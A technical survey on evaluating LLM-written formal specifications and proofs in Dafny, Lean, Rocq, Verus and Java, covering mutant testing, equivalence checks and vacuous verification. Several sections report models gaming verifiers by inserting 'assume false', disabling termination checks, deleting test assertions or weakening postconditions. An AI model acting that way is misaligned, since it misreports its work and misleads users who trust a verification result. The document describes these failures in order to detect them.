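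### When a failed proof counts as a rejection

Step 4 treats a failed proof as evidence that the specification rejects the output. But a verifier can also fail to prove a true statement, which makes the specification look stronger than it is. Lahiri acknowledges this and offers a partial defence, which is that the script tries altered outputs only after Dafny has proved that the specification accepts the right ones. Because the two proofs differ only in one concrete value, Lahiri conjectures that a solver that completed the first proof would probably have completed the second if the statement were true.

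The risk is greater when the mutants are whole programs. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes specifications for C programs and checks them with Frama-C. To measure a specification's strength, the tool makes variants of the program that behave differently and counts a variant as refuted if Frama-C fails to prove at least one part of the specification for it. The language model then uses the variants that pass to write a stronger specification.

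The specification here includes loop invariants as well as postconditions. Suppose the contract of `Max`, the largest-number program, lacks the postcondition that the result occurs in the list, but the loop still has the matching invariant. A variant that stores `a[i] + 1` instead of `a[i]` returns 6 for `[1, 5, 3]`. The weakened contract accepts this result because no element exceeds 6, but the invariant fails, so the tool would count the variant as refuted. Lahiri's method avoids this problem because the replacement body has no loop.

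In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) also measure strength with program mutants, using the verifier OpenJML on specifications of Java programs. When they check whether a specification is correct, they record "unknown" separately from "failure". They also compared their measure of strength with human judgement on 20 specifications. The 8 that people considered complete rejected 91% of mutants on average, and the 12 they considered incomplete rejected 77%. The measure therefore ranks specifications fairly well, but a high score doesn't prove that a specification is complete, because an incomplete one can still reject most mutants.

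Their results also show that strength means little without correctness. When the model CodeLlama-34B was given no examples, its specifications had a strength of 100%, but only 0.1% of them passed verification, or about one of the benchmark's 700 programs.

A more reliable way to handle failed proofs is to require a proof in both directions. *FormalizeWithTest*, a small software project for Lean, has a language model write the specification as a statement about inputs and an output. For a program that adds two numbers, this might be

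```
def add_prop (a b out : Int) : Prop := a + b = out
```

The tool then inserts the numbers from a test, such as 2, 3 and 5, and tries to prove either `add_prop 2 3 5` or its negation. Lean checks any proof it finds. A proof of the statement means the specification accepts the input-output pair, and a proof of the negation means it rejects the pair. If the tool proves neither, the question remains open. This method doesn't need a program, and statements about particular numbers are often easy to prove.

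In a trial on 30 fairly simple competition problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 17 specifications without syntax errors. Ten passed all their tests, one was provably wrong, and six remained undecided. The trial used a fixed set of standard Lean tactics as provers, and current models would probably settle more of the six.

According to the project's description, passing every test gives "high confidence" that the specification is faithful. That is too strong, because the tests contain only correct outputs. If the model had defined `add_prop a b out` as `True`, every test would have passed. The same technique could measure strength if the tool also tried to prove that the specification rejects wrong outputs, for example with `¬ add_prop 2 3 6`.

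### Running the specification on wrong outputs

Wrong outputs are most useful when they differ from the right one in several ways. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, illustrate this with a program that removes the item at a given position from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, counting from 0, the right output is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The postcondition has three parts, and each of the following outputs breaks a different one:

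| Wrong output | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | The list must become exactly one item shorter |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | Items before the position must stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | Items after the position must move one place to the left |

If a model leaves out one of these conditions, the matching wrong output will reveal the omission. Ye and colleagues made at least three wrong cases from each correct one, except where the result is true or false, because then only one wrong output exists.

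Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, apply the idea on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 1,006 competition problems in Rust with Verus specifications, and a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem. The wrong outputs come from three sources:

- A language model writes five subtly faulty versions of the right program. The researchers keep a version only if it passes some of the tests and fails others.
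- A mutation tool makes small changes to the code, such as swapping an operator or negating a condition.
- A script alters right outputs directly, for example by adding 1 to a number or reversing a list.

Their tool Post2Exe translates a Verus postcondition into an ordinary Rust program that takes an input and an output and checks whether the postcondition holds. The researchers run this program on correct outputs, which it should accept, and on incorrect ones, which it should reject. Since the program gives a definite answer for each pair, they don't have to interpret failed proofs.

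In one problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or [−1, −1] if the number is absent. Post2Exe showed that the original specification accepted the output [−9, −8]. It had conditions for positions equal to −1 and for positions of 0 or more, but none that ruled out other negative numbers. The researchers added the condition that each position must be −1 or at least 0.

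Post2Exe translated 854 of the 1,006 postconditions and found 60 that were too weak. These had already passed review by experts in formal verification, so testing can catch weak postconditions that human reviewers miss.

Post2Exe could not handle the remaining 152 postconditions. A program can check a claim about every position in a list by going through the positions one at a time, but it cannot do this for a claim about every integer. Post2Exe also cannot handle claims about all lists of some kind. Two reviewers read each of these postconditions by hand. They disagreed at first on 21, and the review found 13 more that were too weak. In one, a one-way implication allowed the program to return an empty list even when the problem had a solution.

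Harder problems are more likely to need such claims. On problems from the website LeetCode, Post2Exe failed to translate 5% of the postconditions for easy problems and 18% for hard ones. Automatic testing is therefore less often possible for hard problems, whose specifications are also harder to judge by eye.

More capable models do not remove this limit. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, rewrote the specifications of 1,007 VeriContest problems for their own verifier and tested them against the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. The tests confirmed 658. Of the other 349, 134 contained a claim about a range of values that the check could not enumerate, and 169 had tests that did not finish. Most of the rest had no tests. The researchers reviewed these groups, some only by sampling, and found no errors.

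### Proving equivalence with a reference specification

If a trusted specification of the same task exists, a proof can replace the sample of outputs. The candidate is faithful to the reference if the two allow exactly the same behaviour. Xie and colleagues check preconditions in this way. If P is the reference precondition and P′ the candidate, they ask for proofs of

∀x: P(x) ⇒ P′(x) and ∀x: P′(x) ⇒ P(x).

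The first shows that the candidate accepts every valid input, and the second that it rejects every invalid one. They used Post2Exe for postconditions, which they judged too complex for current models to compare reliably.

That judgement may soon be out of date. In the experiment by Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 theorems stating that the benchmark's programs meet their specifications. Proving that two specifications are equivalent is a different kind of task, but it is probably less of an obstacle than it was.

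Thakur and colleagues built the benchmark CLEVER around such proofs. A model reads a plain-language description, writes a specification in Lean, and must then prove it equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person. The proof covers every input and output, and works even for specifications that no computer can run. But these proofs were longer and harder than proofs that a program is correct. In the original experiments, no method proved equivalence for more than 3 of the 161 specifications.

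Equivalence is also a yes-or-no test. As Lahiri points out, it rejects both the condition `true` and a specification that lacks one small detail, so it cannot measure how strong an imperfect specification is.

A reference specification can itself be wrong. Each CLEVER specification took an average of 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review, but Sosso, Arora and Spitters found in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) that 80 of the 161 were arguably wrong. They had three AI systems attempt the benchmark and explain each failed equivalence proof. CLEVER's authors reviewed and accepted all the findings. Earlier work that tested the specifications on generated inputs had flagged only 18, so attempting an equivalence proof can be a good way to find errors in specifications, even if it is an unfair way to grade a model.

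A correct specification can fail to match a correct reference, because plain-language descriptions often leave something open, such as what should happen for an invalid input, and two people may reasonably settle it differently. On the 80 entries where the reference was sound, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a defensible specification for 78 but proved equivalence for only 65. The model itself judged which specifications were defensible, although the researchers inspected its reasoning. They also asked Claude to write specifications for up to four different readings of each description where it had failed to match the reference. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications were equivalent to the reference.

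The form of the theorem in CLEVER causes a further problem. It states that for every program f,

(f meets P on every input) ⇔ (f meets Q on every input).

P and Q count as equivalent only if the same programs meet both. The number of programs that meet a specification is the product of the number of outputs it allows for each input. If it allows no output for even one input, the product is zero and no program meets it. Any two specifications with this defect are therefore equivalent according to the theorem, however much they differ on other inputs.

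This defect is easy to introduce by accident. A specification of `Max` should say that if the list is not empty, the result is its largest element. If someone instead writes that the list is not empty and the result is its largest element, no program can meet the specification, because it is false for the empty list whatever the program returns. Sosso and colleagues found this confusion of "if" with "and" in 15 of the CLEVER references, and Claude proved two equivalences in which neither specification could be met.

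They suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time. In terms of input-output pairs, the theorem would then be

∀x, y: P(x, y) ⇔ Q(x, y),

which holds only if P and Q allow the same outputs for every input. Alternatively, the benchmark could require a program that provably meets each specification, which would rule out specifications that no program can meet.

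## Turning plain-language requirements into postconditions and tests

A specification has to exist before anyone can measure its strength, and today a language model often writes it. Researchers call the automatic translation of a plain-language requirement into a specification autoformalisation. Most systems go through the same steps:

1. A prompt gives the model the requirement and some context, such as the function's header, a few examples or existing code.
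2. The model writes a specification in a fixed form, such as a Python function or a Dafny contract.
3. A compiler or verifier checks the text, and in many systems the error messages go back to the model for another attempt.
4. If several versions survive, the system chooses one.

### Two readings of "remove the duplicates"

Suppose a user asks for a function that removes the duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 2, 3], this could mean keeping one copy of each item, which gives [1, 2, 3], or dropping every item that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3]. The two postconditions below are Python functions that take the original list `a` and the result `r`:

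```
def keep_one(a, r):
    return (all(r.count(x) == 1 for x in a)
            and all(x in a for x in r))

def keep_none(a, r):
    return (all(r.count(x) == (1 if a.count(x) == 1 else 0) for x in a)
            and all(x in a for x in r))
```

`keep_one` and `keep_none` accept the same results for a list without repeats, so a test that expects [4, 7] for the input [4, 7] cannot tell them apart. If the list has a repeat, no result satisfies both, because `keep_one` requires exactly one copy of the repeated item and `keep_none` requires zero. So if a model picks the wrong reading, its postcondition rejects every correct result for lists with repeats.

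Neither function restricts the order of the result. For [3, 1, 3, 2], `keep_one` accepts 1, 2 and 3 in any of their six orders. If the user wants to preserve the original order, the `keep_none` reading allows only [1, 2], but the result under the `keep_one` reading depends on which 3 is kept. Keeping the first gives [3, 1, 2], and keeping the last gives [1, 3, 2]. An example in the request, such as [3, 1, 3, 2] → [3, 1, 2], settles which reading is meant, what order the result should have, and which copy to keep.

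A single word can make a requirement ambiguous. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, point out that people use "positive" to mean either x > 0 or x ≥ 0. Both formulas are reasonable translations, so a better translator would not remove the ambiguity.

### What each form can express

The `keep_one` postcondition looks like this as a Dafny contract:

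```
method Dedupe(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall x :: x in r <==> x in a
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] != r[j]
```

In Lean, it becomes a theorem about a function `dedupe`, where `Nodup` means that no item occurs twice:

```
theorem dedupe_spec (a : List Int) :
    (dedupe a).Nodup ∧ ∀ x, x ∈ dedupe a ↔ x ∈ a
```

An ACSL specification for a C version would also have to state which memory the function may read and change. The table compares these forms with simpler ones.

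| Form | What it can express | How a computer checks the program |
|---|---|---|
| Single test case | The right output for one input | Runs the program once |
| Property test | Any condition that a program can evaluate, including one that relates several runs | Runs the program on many generated inputs |
| Executable assertion | Any condition on a single run that a program can evaluate | Evaluates the condition each time the program runs |
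| Dafny or ACSL contract | Conditions on every run, including claims about all integers | A verifier tries to prove the contract for every allowed input |
| Lean theorem | Almost any mathematical statement about the program | The kernel checks a proof that a person or a model has written |

A single test case is easy to read, but it is too strict when the user would accept several outputs. If order doesn't matter, a test that expects [1, 2, 3] wrongly rejects [3, 2, 1]. Property tests avoid this by checking a condition instead of an exact output. For example, removing duplicates twice should give the same result as removing them once. This property holds under both readings of the requirement, so the test doesn't depend on which one the model chose. However, a program that returns its input unchanged also passes.

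Contracts and theorems cover the most inputs, but they are harder to check against the requirement. Anyone can run `keep_one` on a few right and wrong outputs, whereas a contract that makes a claim about all integers may need a proof for each output.

Some requirements also need more than "for all" and "there exists". Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, describe a program whose input must be a string of properly nested brackets, which their precondition checks with a recursive function. Recursion is common in longer formal specifications too. In *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, which uses the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), human experts defined recursive functions in about 40% of their specifications, and the three strongest models did so about as often. When the researchers rewrote the human specifications without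 recursive functions, the specifications became longer and a model proved fewer of the test cases.

### What the prompt contains

Prompts differ most in whether they include code. Prasetya and colleagues leave it out because they wanted to test translation from the description alone. A specification derived from code can also inherit the code's bugs. Their prompt describes the program, lists a few inputs with their outputs, and asks the model to state the postcondition in English before writing it as a Python function with a given header.

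Ye and colleagues tested specification writing with Verina, their Lean benchmark. They gave the model a description, the function's header and two worked examples from other tasks, and told it to make the precondition "as permissive as possible". Adding the reference program barely changed the results. o4-mini wrote a correct specification in 51.0% of attempts without the program and 50.6% with it. But the reference program was correct, and a faulty one can mislead the model.

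Other prompts rely much more on code. In the Rocq study, the model sees a reference program as well as the description. In the Java experiments in *VeriAct* (Misu, Ma and Lopes, 2026), the model sees only the code. The researchers rename every class to `Solution` and every method to `solve()` so that a name such as `BinarySearch` cannot reveal the program's purpose. The model has to infer a contract from the program's behaviour, without any statement of what the user wanted.

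### Repairing errors

Many LLM-written specifications do not compile. In Verina, 23% of the postconditions by OpenAI's o3 failed to compile, as did 22% of the specifications by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 85% of those by GPT-4o in the Rocq study. Models tend to invent functions or misuse types in these languages. These errors are becoming less common in at least some languages. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, which uses Dafny, GPT-4 made syntax errors in 27% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%.

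The usual remedy is to return the error message to the model. In the Dafny study, models had to add everything the verifier needed to 110 working programs, including contracts, loop invariants and intermediate assertions. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 52% of the programs with five independent attempts at each, and on 90% with one attempt and up to four repairs based on error messages. Much of this gain came from completing proofs, so it overstates how much repair helps with translation alone.

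Models can also satisfy the checker by cheating, so the repair prompt forbids adding unproved `assume` statements, switching off the termination check, and deleting test assertions. The researchers still recommend inspecting the result by hand.

A repair loop can fix only the errors that its checker detects. Compilers and verifiers both accept the postcondition `true`. If the only goal is to eliminate error messages, weakening the postcondition is often the easiest way to do it.

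### Choosing between candidates

The Dafny system runs Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 side by side. It ranks versions that pass the verifier highest, and breaks ties in favour of shorter ones, then ones that verify faster. Favouring short contracts would normally select weak ones, but here the contract must also pass a set of tests.

Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate selection method in a tool named Monty, which translates single sentences about Java methods into executable assertions. For example, one sentence requires a list to hold a new element at the chosen index after an insertion, provided that the index is valid. The tool works as follows:

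1. A model writes five candidate assertions, and the tool discards any that don't compile.
2. A test generator runs the method on many inputs and records whether each candidate holds, fails or crashes.
3. A model translates each candidate back into English. A judge, also a language model, compares this with the original sentence clause by clause and gives a score from −1 to 1. The tool averages eight such scores and drops candidates below 0.6.
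4. The tool keeps the highest-scoring candidate that held in the tests and the highest-scoring one that did not.
5. If both exist, it looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user which behaviour is right.

The list example shows why the tool needs both tests and a judge. One candidate accepted only indexes less than the length of the list, which left out insertion at the end, and the judge gave it a low score. Another candidate crashed when the inserted element was `null`, Java's value for "no object". The judge gave it a perfect score because its English translation looked right, and only the tests exposed the problem.

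Most earlier tools assume the program is right and keep whichever candidate the program satisfies. For "remove the duplicates", they would choose `keep_one` if the program keeps one copy and `keep_none` if it keeps none. This is reasonable for documenting trusted code, but not for checking whether the program is right. Liu and colleagues avoid the assumption by keeping one candidate of each kind.

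Monty was tested on 541 assertions for 22 Java classes. It may decline to answer, so the main question is how many of the answers it gives are right.

| Model and dataset | First candidate right | Answers given by Monty | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 416 assertions | 312 | 344 | 315 |
| GPT-5.5, 96 of these | 85 | 91 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, the same 96 | 87 | 95 | 88 |

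For the small model Qwen2.5-Coder, the tool raised the share of correct answers from 75% to 92%, mostly by withholding incorrect ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, it found only one more correct assertion and gave no answer for one task.

Most of these sentences are probably easier than real requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them by describing the reference assertions, so each one was already close to a formula. On 39 sentences written by a person, GPT-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 74% right on the first attempt, compared with 85% on the main dataset.

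Deliberately false sentences were even harder to translate. The researchers altered 66 assertions so that they no longer described the code. A faithful translation should also be false, but GPT-oss translated only 36 correctly at the first attempt, and Qwen2.5-Coder only 11. The researchers suspect that models are biased toward assertions that look valid. This is a serious weakness in a tool for finding bugs, because the tool needs to detect when the user's sentence doesn't match what the program does.

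The question to the user rarely mattered. For each of the two models tested, the main dataset had only nine cases where the tool asked the question and at least one of the two candidates was right. The experiment also used the reference assertion, not a person, to answer the question, so it doesn't show how well people would answer.

### Preconditions and postconditions in Python

Prasetya and colleagues tested 24 models on 40 tasks. They adapted the tasks from HumanEval but changed the wording and details so that models could not simply recall answers from their training data. For example, a request for all numbers without an even digit became a request for all numbers with a digit divisible by k. Each model had ten attempts at every postcondition and each of the 19 preconditions. An answer counted as right if it agreed with the reference on every test, including tests with wrong outputs.

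Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a 78% chance of answering correctly in one attempt, averaged over preconditions and postconditions. The best open-weight models reached 47%. Many of the weaker ones failed because they returned explanations instead of code, or functions that crashed. All of these models are now old, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than their ranking.

The models generally did better on preconditions, but the preconditions were also easier. Seventeen of the 19 preconditions needed at most simple "for all" or "there exists" conditions. Only 12 of the 40 postconditions were that simple, and the rest needed nested conditions, loops or recursion. The experiment therefore can't show whether models do better on preconditions than on postconditions of the same difficulty.

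The choice of tests affected the results considerably. The researchers wrote 603 tests for the postconditions by hand, which exercised every branch of the reference programs. They then generated 1,662 more by running the programs, and altered versions of them, on automatically chosen inputs. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that had passed the handwritten tests, 32, or 9.6%, failed the larger set, leaving roughly 300 correct answers out of 400.

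Some of the failures came from details that a person might also miss:

- One task asks for the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter. No model solved it in ten attempts. The best answers passed 93% of the tests but also counted repeated digits, as in "11".
- Another task replaces runs of spaces with a dash. Some answers by Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated a vertical tab, a rarely used control character, as a space. A generated test marked this as wrong, although the researchers accept that the description was ambiguous.
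- A third task involves rounding down a × b / c. GPT-4o's answer failed a single test because of a tiny error in the computer's arithmetic.

Whether the answer is wrong in the last two cases depends on what the user meant. Generated tests are good at finding such inputs, but whether a test passes depends on the reference postcondition, which reflects one person's reading of the requirement.

### Lean specifications

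Each of Verina's 189 tasks requires a precondition and a postcondition in Lean. Ye and colleagues first tried to prove that each condition matched the reference, but the provers they used succeeded for fewer than 4% of the specifications, so nearly all the scores come from tests. In these tests, Lean evaluates the specification on correct and incorrect cases, or searches for a counterexample if direct evaluation fails. When the researchers inspected 20 specifications that had passed the tests but had no proof, all 20 were correct.

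The best of the ten general-purpose models, o3, got both conditions right in 52.3% of attempts. The details show where the rest went:

| Result for o3 | Preconditions | Postconditions |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 6.2% | 23.1% |
| Accepted every valid input or right output | 88.7% | 57.1% |
| Failed this check | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Undecided | 3.5% | 17.5% |
| Rejected every invalid input or wrong output | 82.0% | 60.2% |
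| Failed this check | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| Undecided | 2.1% | 14.9% |

Very few of o3's postconditions were shown to be wrong. Most of those not counted in the 52.3% either didn't compile or were too complex for the tests to decide. For instance, one model defined the longest increasing subsequence with a claim about every possible list of integers, and no test can check them all. The 52.3% is therefore a lower bound on how often o3 expressed the requirement correctly.

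The preconditions usually compiled, but almost one in ten allowed inputs that the requirement excluded. In one task, both lists must contain only distinct numbers and the first must be part of the second. The model o4-mini wrote the precondition `True`, which enforces neither condition.

The opposite mistake, a precondition that is too strict, is more dangerous for a user who relies on a proof. One task allows k to be at most the number of distinct items in a list, but o4-mini's precondition required k to be smaller than that number. A proof would therefore not cover the valid input of the list [5] with k = 1.

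Boundary cases also caused errors in postconditions. One task is to find the smallest single-digit prime that divides n, or return 0 if there is none or if n is 0. Every number divides 0, so o4-mini's postcondition rejected the required answer for n = 0 and accepted 2. In another task, the program adds two numbers stored as lists of digits in reverse order. The model left out the rule against leading zeros, so its postcondition accepted [2, 1, 0] as well as [2, 1] for the number 12.

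### When the prover is at fault

The Rocq study, *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, examines the undecided cases more closely. Six models wrote specifications for the 164 HumanEval problems. A model then had to prove that each specification accepts the right output for every test, with up to three attempts at each proof. There were 756 tests per problem on average. Specifications that passed were then checked against ten wrong outputs per problem.

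Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first, with 46 of its 164 specifications (28%) passing all the tests. Of the 164, 128 compiled and 100 passed the first test. Specifications that experts had written and reviewed did only slightly better. With Gemini as the prover, 50 of them (30%) passed all the tests.

Most of the experts' specifications were presumably right, so the prover must have caused most of their failures. The researchers call this a "duality" because either the specification or the prover may be to blame when a check fails. Changing the prover can therefore change a model's score even if the model's specifications stay the same. GPT-5's specifications passed in 12 cases when GPT-5 wrote the proofs and in 25 when Gemini did.

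The check with wrong outputs has the opposite bias, because a specification fails it only if the prover can show that the specification accepts a wrong output. For all six models, every specification that passed the tests with right outputs also passed this check. The researchers conclude that specifications that pass many tests are usually precise. That may be true of simple problems, but the prover often failed to confirm that a specification accepts right outputs, so it could also have failed to show that some specifications accept wrong ones.

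### Java contracts that verify but require little

A successful proof can be just as misleading. Misu and colleagues collected contracts for two sets of Java methods and checked them with the verifier OpenJML. They then used Spec-Harness, a set of four measures, to score each contract that passed. Two of the measures apply Lahiri's method to the postcondition, using correct and altered outputs. The other two test whether the precondition accepts valid inputs and rejects invalid ones.

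The researchers call a contract "meaningfully verified" if its postcondition accepts at least half of the right outputs and rejects at least half of the altered ones. Most of the apparent successes failed even this lenient test. Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and deletes whatever the verifier refutes, produced verified contracts for 87% of the 120 methods in the first set, but meaningfully verified ones for only 2%. For SpecGen, which uses language models, the corresponding rates were 54% and 24%. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced meaningfully verified contracts for 50% of the methods. On the second set, with 662 mostly harder methods, no model exceeded 11%.

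Part of this fall may have a different cause. The right outputs in the tests come from code that OpenJML had already verified against the contract, so the postcondition should hold for all of them. Low scores for accepting right outputs therefore suggest that narrow preconditions excluded some inputs or that the verifier failed to complete some proofs. Houdini's sharp drop is easier to interpret, because its templates produce conditions that almost any output satisfies.

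VeriAct, the researchers' own system, adds these measures to the repair loop. A model writes a contract and corrects the errors the verifier reports. Once the contract verifies, the model sees its Spec-Harness scores and tries to improve them, for up to three rounds. The first round usually fixed syntax and types, and the second strengthened weak postconditions. With GPT-4o, the rate of meaningful verification was 5% higher than with the best optimised prompts on the first set of methods and 12% higher on the second. Some improvement is to be expected, because the system gets feedback from the same measures that determine its final score. A test with new wrong outputs would show how much of the improvement carries over.

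### Why 110 Dafny programs gave a much higher rate

The result was far better in the Dafny study. After the two models had finished their repairs, the researchers compared the contracts for all 110 programs with experts' contracts and judged 106 (96.4%) to be logically equivalent.

The test assertions probably contributed a lot to this. Dafny checks them without running the program. If a test searches for 3 in [1, 4, 4, 6] and asserts that the result is −1, the verifier must derive −1 from the contract alone. If the postcondition requires only that any valid position returned contain the number, −2 is also possible and the assertion fails. A single test like this checks that the contract excludes every wrong output for its input, whereas the methods based on altered outputs check only the outputs they try.

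The models could read these assertions, and the repair loop continued until the assertions passed. The researchers examined 165 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. In 7 of them, the program met its contract, and only the tests revealed that the postcondition was too weak.

The remaining four contracts had errors that ordinary tests miss. Three preconditions were too permissive, and one postcondition was too strict. One precondition, for example, didn't require an array to be non-empty, although the program handled empty arrays safely. The researchers added assertions that should fail, such as a claim that a search always returns the first of two matching positions. When they reported the assertions that wrongly passed, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four contracts.

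The studies differ in the following ways:

| Form | What the model reads | Attempts | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | Description and examples | One | Agreement with the reference on every test | 78% |
| Lean specifications | Description and function header | One | Right verdict on all right and wrong cases | 52% |
| Rocq specifications | Description and a right program | One | A model proves every test with a right output, and no wrong output | 28% |
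| Java contracts | Code without names | Depends on the method | Verified, and at least half right on each kind of output | 50% and under 11% |
| Java assertions | One sentence and the class's documentation | One | Equivalence with the reference | 91% |
| Dafny contracts | A right program, comments and test assertions | Up to ten, with repairs | Researchers judge the contract equivalent to an expert's | 96% |

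These percentages measure different things, so ranking them would be a poor way to compare the languages or the models. Claude Opus 4.5's Rocq specifications passed in 14.6% of cases, while in Dafny, working alone, it produced annotations that verified for 96.4% of the programs. That figure matches the share of equivalent contracts only by coincidence. In Dafny the model had test assertions and error messages, and a solver did most of the proving. In Rocq it had one attempt at each specification, and another model had to prove hundreds of test cases.

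None of these studies gave the same model the same tasks with and without test assertions, so it is unknown how much of the difference the assertions explain. The Dafny programs were also correct from the start. A model that reads a correct program and its expected outputs has most of the requirement in precise form, which a user with only a plain-language request cannot provide.

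## Proofs that establish nothing about the task

Many evaluations of LLM-written programs report only how many programs a verifier accepted. Some of those programs pass vacuously, meaning that verification would succeed whatever result they returned.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which proving a Hoare triple {P} C {Q} establishes nothing about the task. If P is false for every input, or Q is true for every result, the triple holds for any program C. The table lists the usual causes, again for `Max`, the program that returns the largest number in a list.

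| Cause | Example | Why the proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No postcondition | The contract has only a `requires` line | The contract makes no claim about the result |
| A postcondition that is always true | `ensures m == m` | Every number equals itself |
| A named predicate that is always true | `ensures IsMax(a, m)`, where the body of `IsMax` is `true` | The name suggests a condition, but every result satisfies it |
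| Contradictory preconditions | `requires a.Length > 0` and `requires a.Length == 0` | No input satisfies both, so the verifier has no case to check |
| An assumed fact | `assume false;` at the start of the program | Any claim follows from a false one |

A program that uses `assume false` has no real proof, though its contract may be faithful to the task. In the other cases the proof is valid, but any result would satisfy the contract.

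If only the postcondition is missing, Dafny still checks array bounds and termination, so the proof has some value. With contradictory preconditions or `assume false`, even these checks pass automatically.

### Assumptions and contradictions

The verifier's success message doesn't show whether a proof relies on an assumed fact. *DafnyBench* (2024), a benchmark in which models restore missing proof steps, includes a program that a model "proved" by inserting `assume false`. Dafny reported "3 verified, 0 errors", as it did for a genuine proof of the same program. The benchmark counts such answers as failures.

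This kind of cheating is easy to block, because a tool can search the text for the keywords involved. For VeriContest, Xie and colleagues used Verus's `--no-cheating` option. This option rejects `assume` and `admit`, which accept a statement without proof, and two other keywords that make Verus trust a function without checking its body.

Contradictory preconditions are harder to spot, because each condition may look reasonable alone. Suppose a C function has the precondition x < 0, and its contract adds that the result must be 42 whenever x > 0. If the function returns x, it still passes verification in Frama-C, because the precondition rules out x > 0. Frama-C has an optional "smoke test" that detects such cases. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a verifier for blockchain programs with a similar check, which flags a rule if its preconditions exclude every input.

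*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) reports a contradiction that a check of the statement's meaning had missed. A system had translated a published formula about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals into Lean. A model then translated the Lean statement back into English, and a judge found it faithful to the original. A later review of the proof showed that two hypotheses, one about completeness and one about ordering, contradicted each other. The project now replaces each theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement, `VacQ`, and checks whether the same proof still works. If it does, the proof doesn't depend on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other.

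Dafny can also warn about contradictory assumptions, but the programmer has to turn the warning on. Finding parts of a program that played no role in the proof takes a more manual step, according to Dafny (2023), which gives the example of a binary search without a specification.

### Two wrong programs for the maximum

Suppose a model has to return the largest number in a list. It first writes a predicate that says what this means, and then a method:

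```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= m
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  m := nums[0];
}
```

`MaxCorrect` fully specifies the task, but the method never uses it. Dafny accepts the program after proving only that the list is not empty, so `nums[0]` exists. For [5, 3, 7], the program returns 5, although the largest item is 7.

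The next version does mention the predicate:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

This program returns 0 for every list, and Dafny accepts it because 0 ≥ 0. The contract rejects −1, so it isn't strictly vacuous, but it accepts every nonnegative number for [5, 3, 7] and rejects the correct answer, −3, for [−3, −5]. Someone who saw only the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` and the verifier's result would have no reason to suspect either problem.

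Both examples follow Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, who measured how often such programs occur in practice.

### A pipeline that hides Dafny from the user

Their main test case is a system from Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), in *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation*. The user asks for a Python function in plain language and never sees any Dafny code. The system works as follows:

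1. A language model translates the request into a Dafny specification and describes it to the user in English.
2. The user corrects the description or agrees to it.
3. The model writes a Dafny program with a proof, and revises it until the verifier accepts it.
4. Dafny generates extra tests and compiles the program to Python.

In a demonstration, the user asked for a number sequence in which each term is the sum of three earlier ones, but typed n − 4 instead of n − 3. With this typo, the term for n = 3 depends on a term for n = −1, which doesn't exist. The model invented a starting value for n = 3, and the specification passed Dafny's checks. The user noticed the extra value in the English description and corrected the typo.

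With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system produced verified programs for 144 of the 164 HumanEval problems, and 127 of these programs passed all the tests. Li and colleagues attribute only about half of the 17 failures to a wrong algorithm, and the rest to ambiguous requests or differences between Dafny's data types and Python's.

In the sequence example, the contract has a postcondition requiring the result to equal a recursive definition of the sequence. The sample program in the prompt instead shows a method with no postcondition and a placeholder body, followed by the user's tests as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes that `expect` statements hold during verification and checks them only when the program runs, so a model that copies this pattern gives the verifier nothing to prove about the result.

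Tests written as `assert` statements, like those in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, would have exposed the omission, because Dafny must prove them from the contract.

### Three meanings of "verified"

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single verification rate combines three separate properties:

- **Verifier acceptance:** the verifier reports no errors.
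- **Reference to the specification:** the contract uses a predicate or function that the specification defines.
- **Fidelity to the requirement:** the specification captures what the user wanted.

They test for a reference to the specification with a simple rule. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the postconditions of a method, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that occur in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification S defines. The method passes if

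n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S): p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ).

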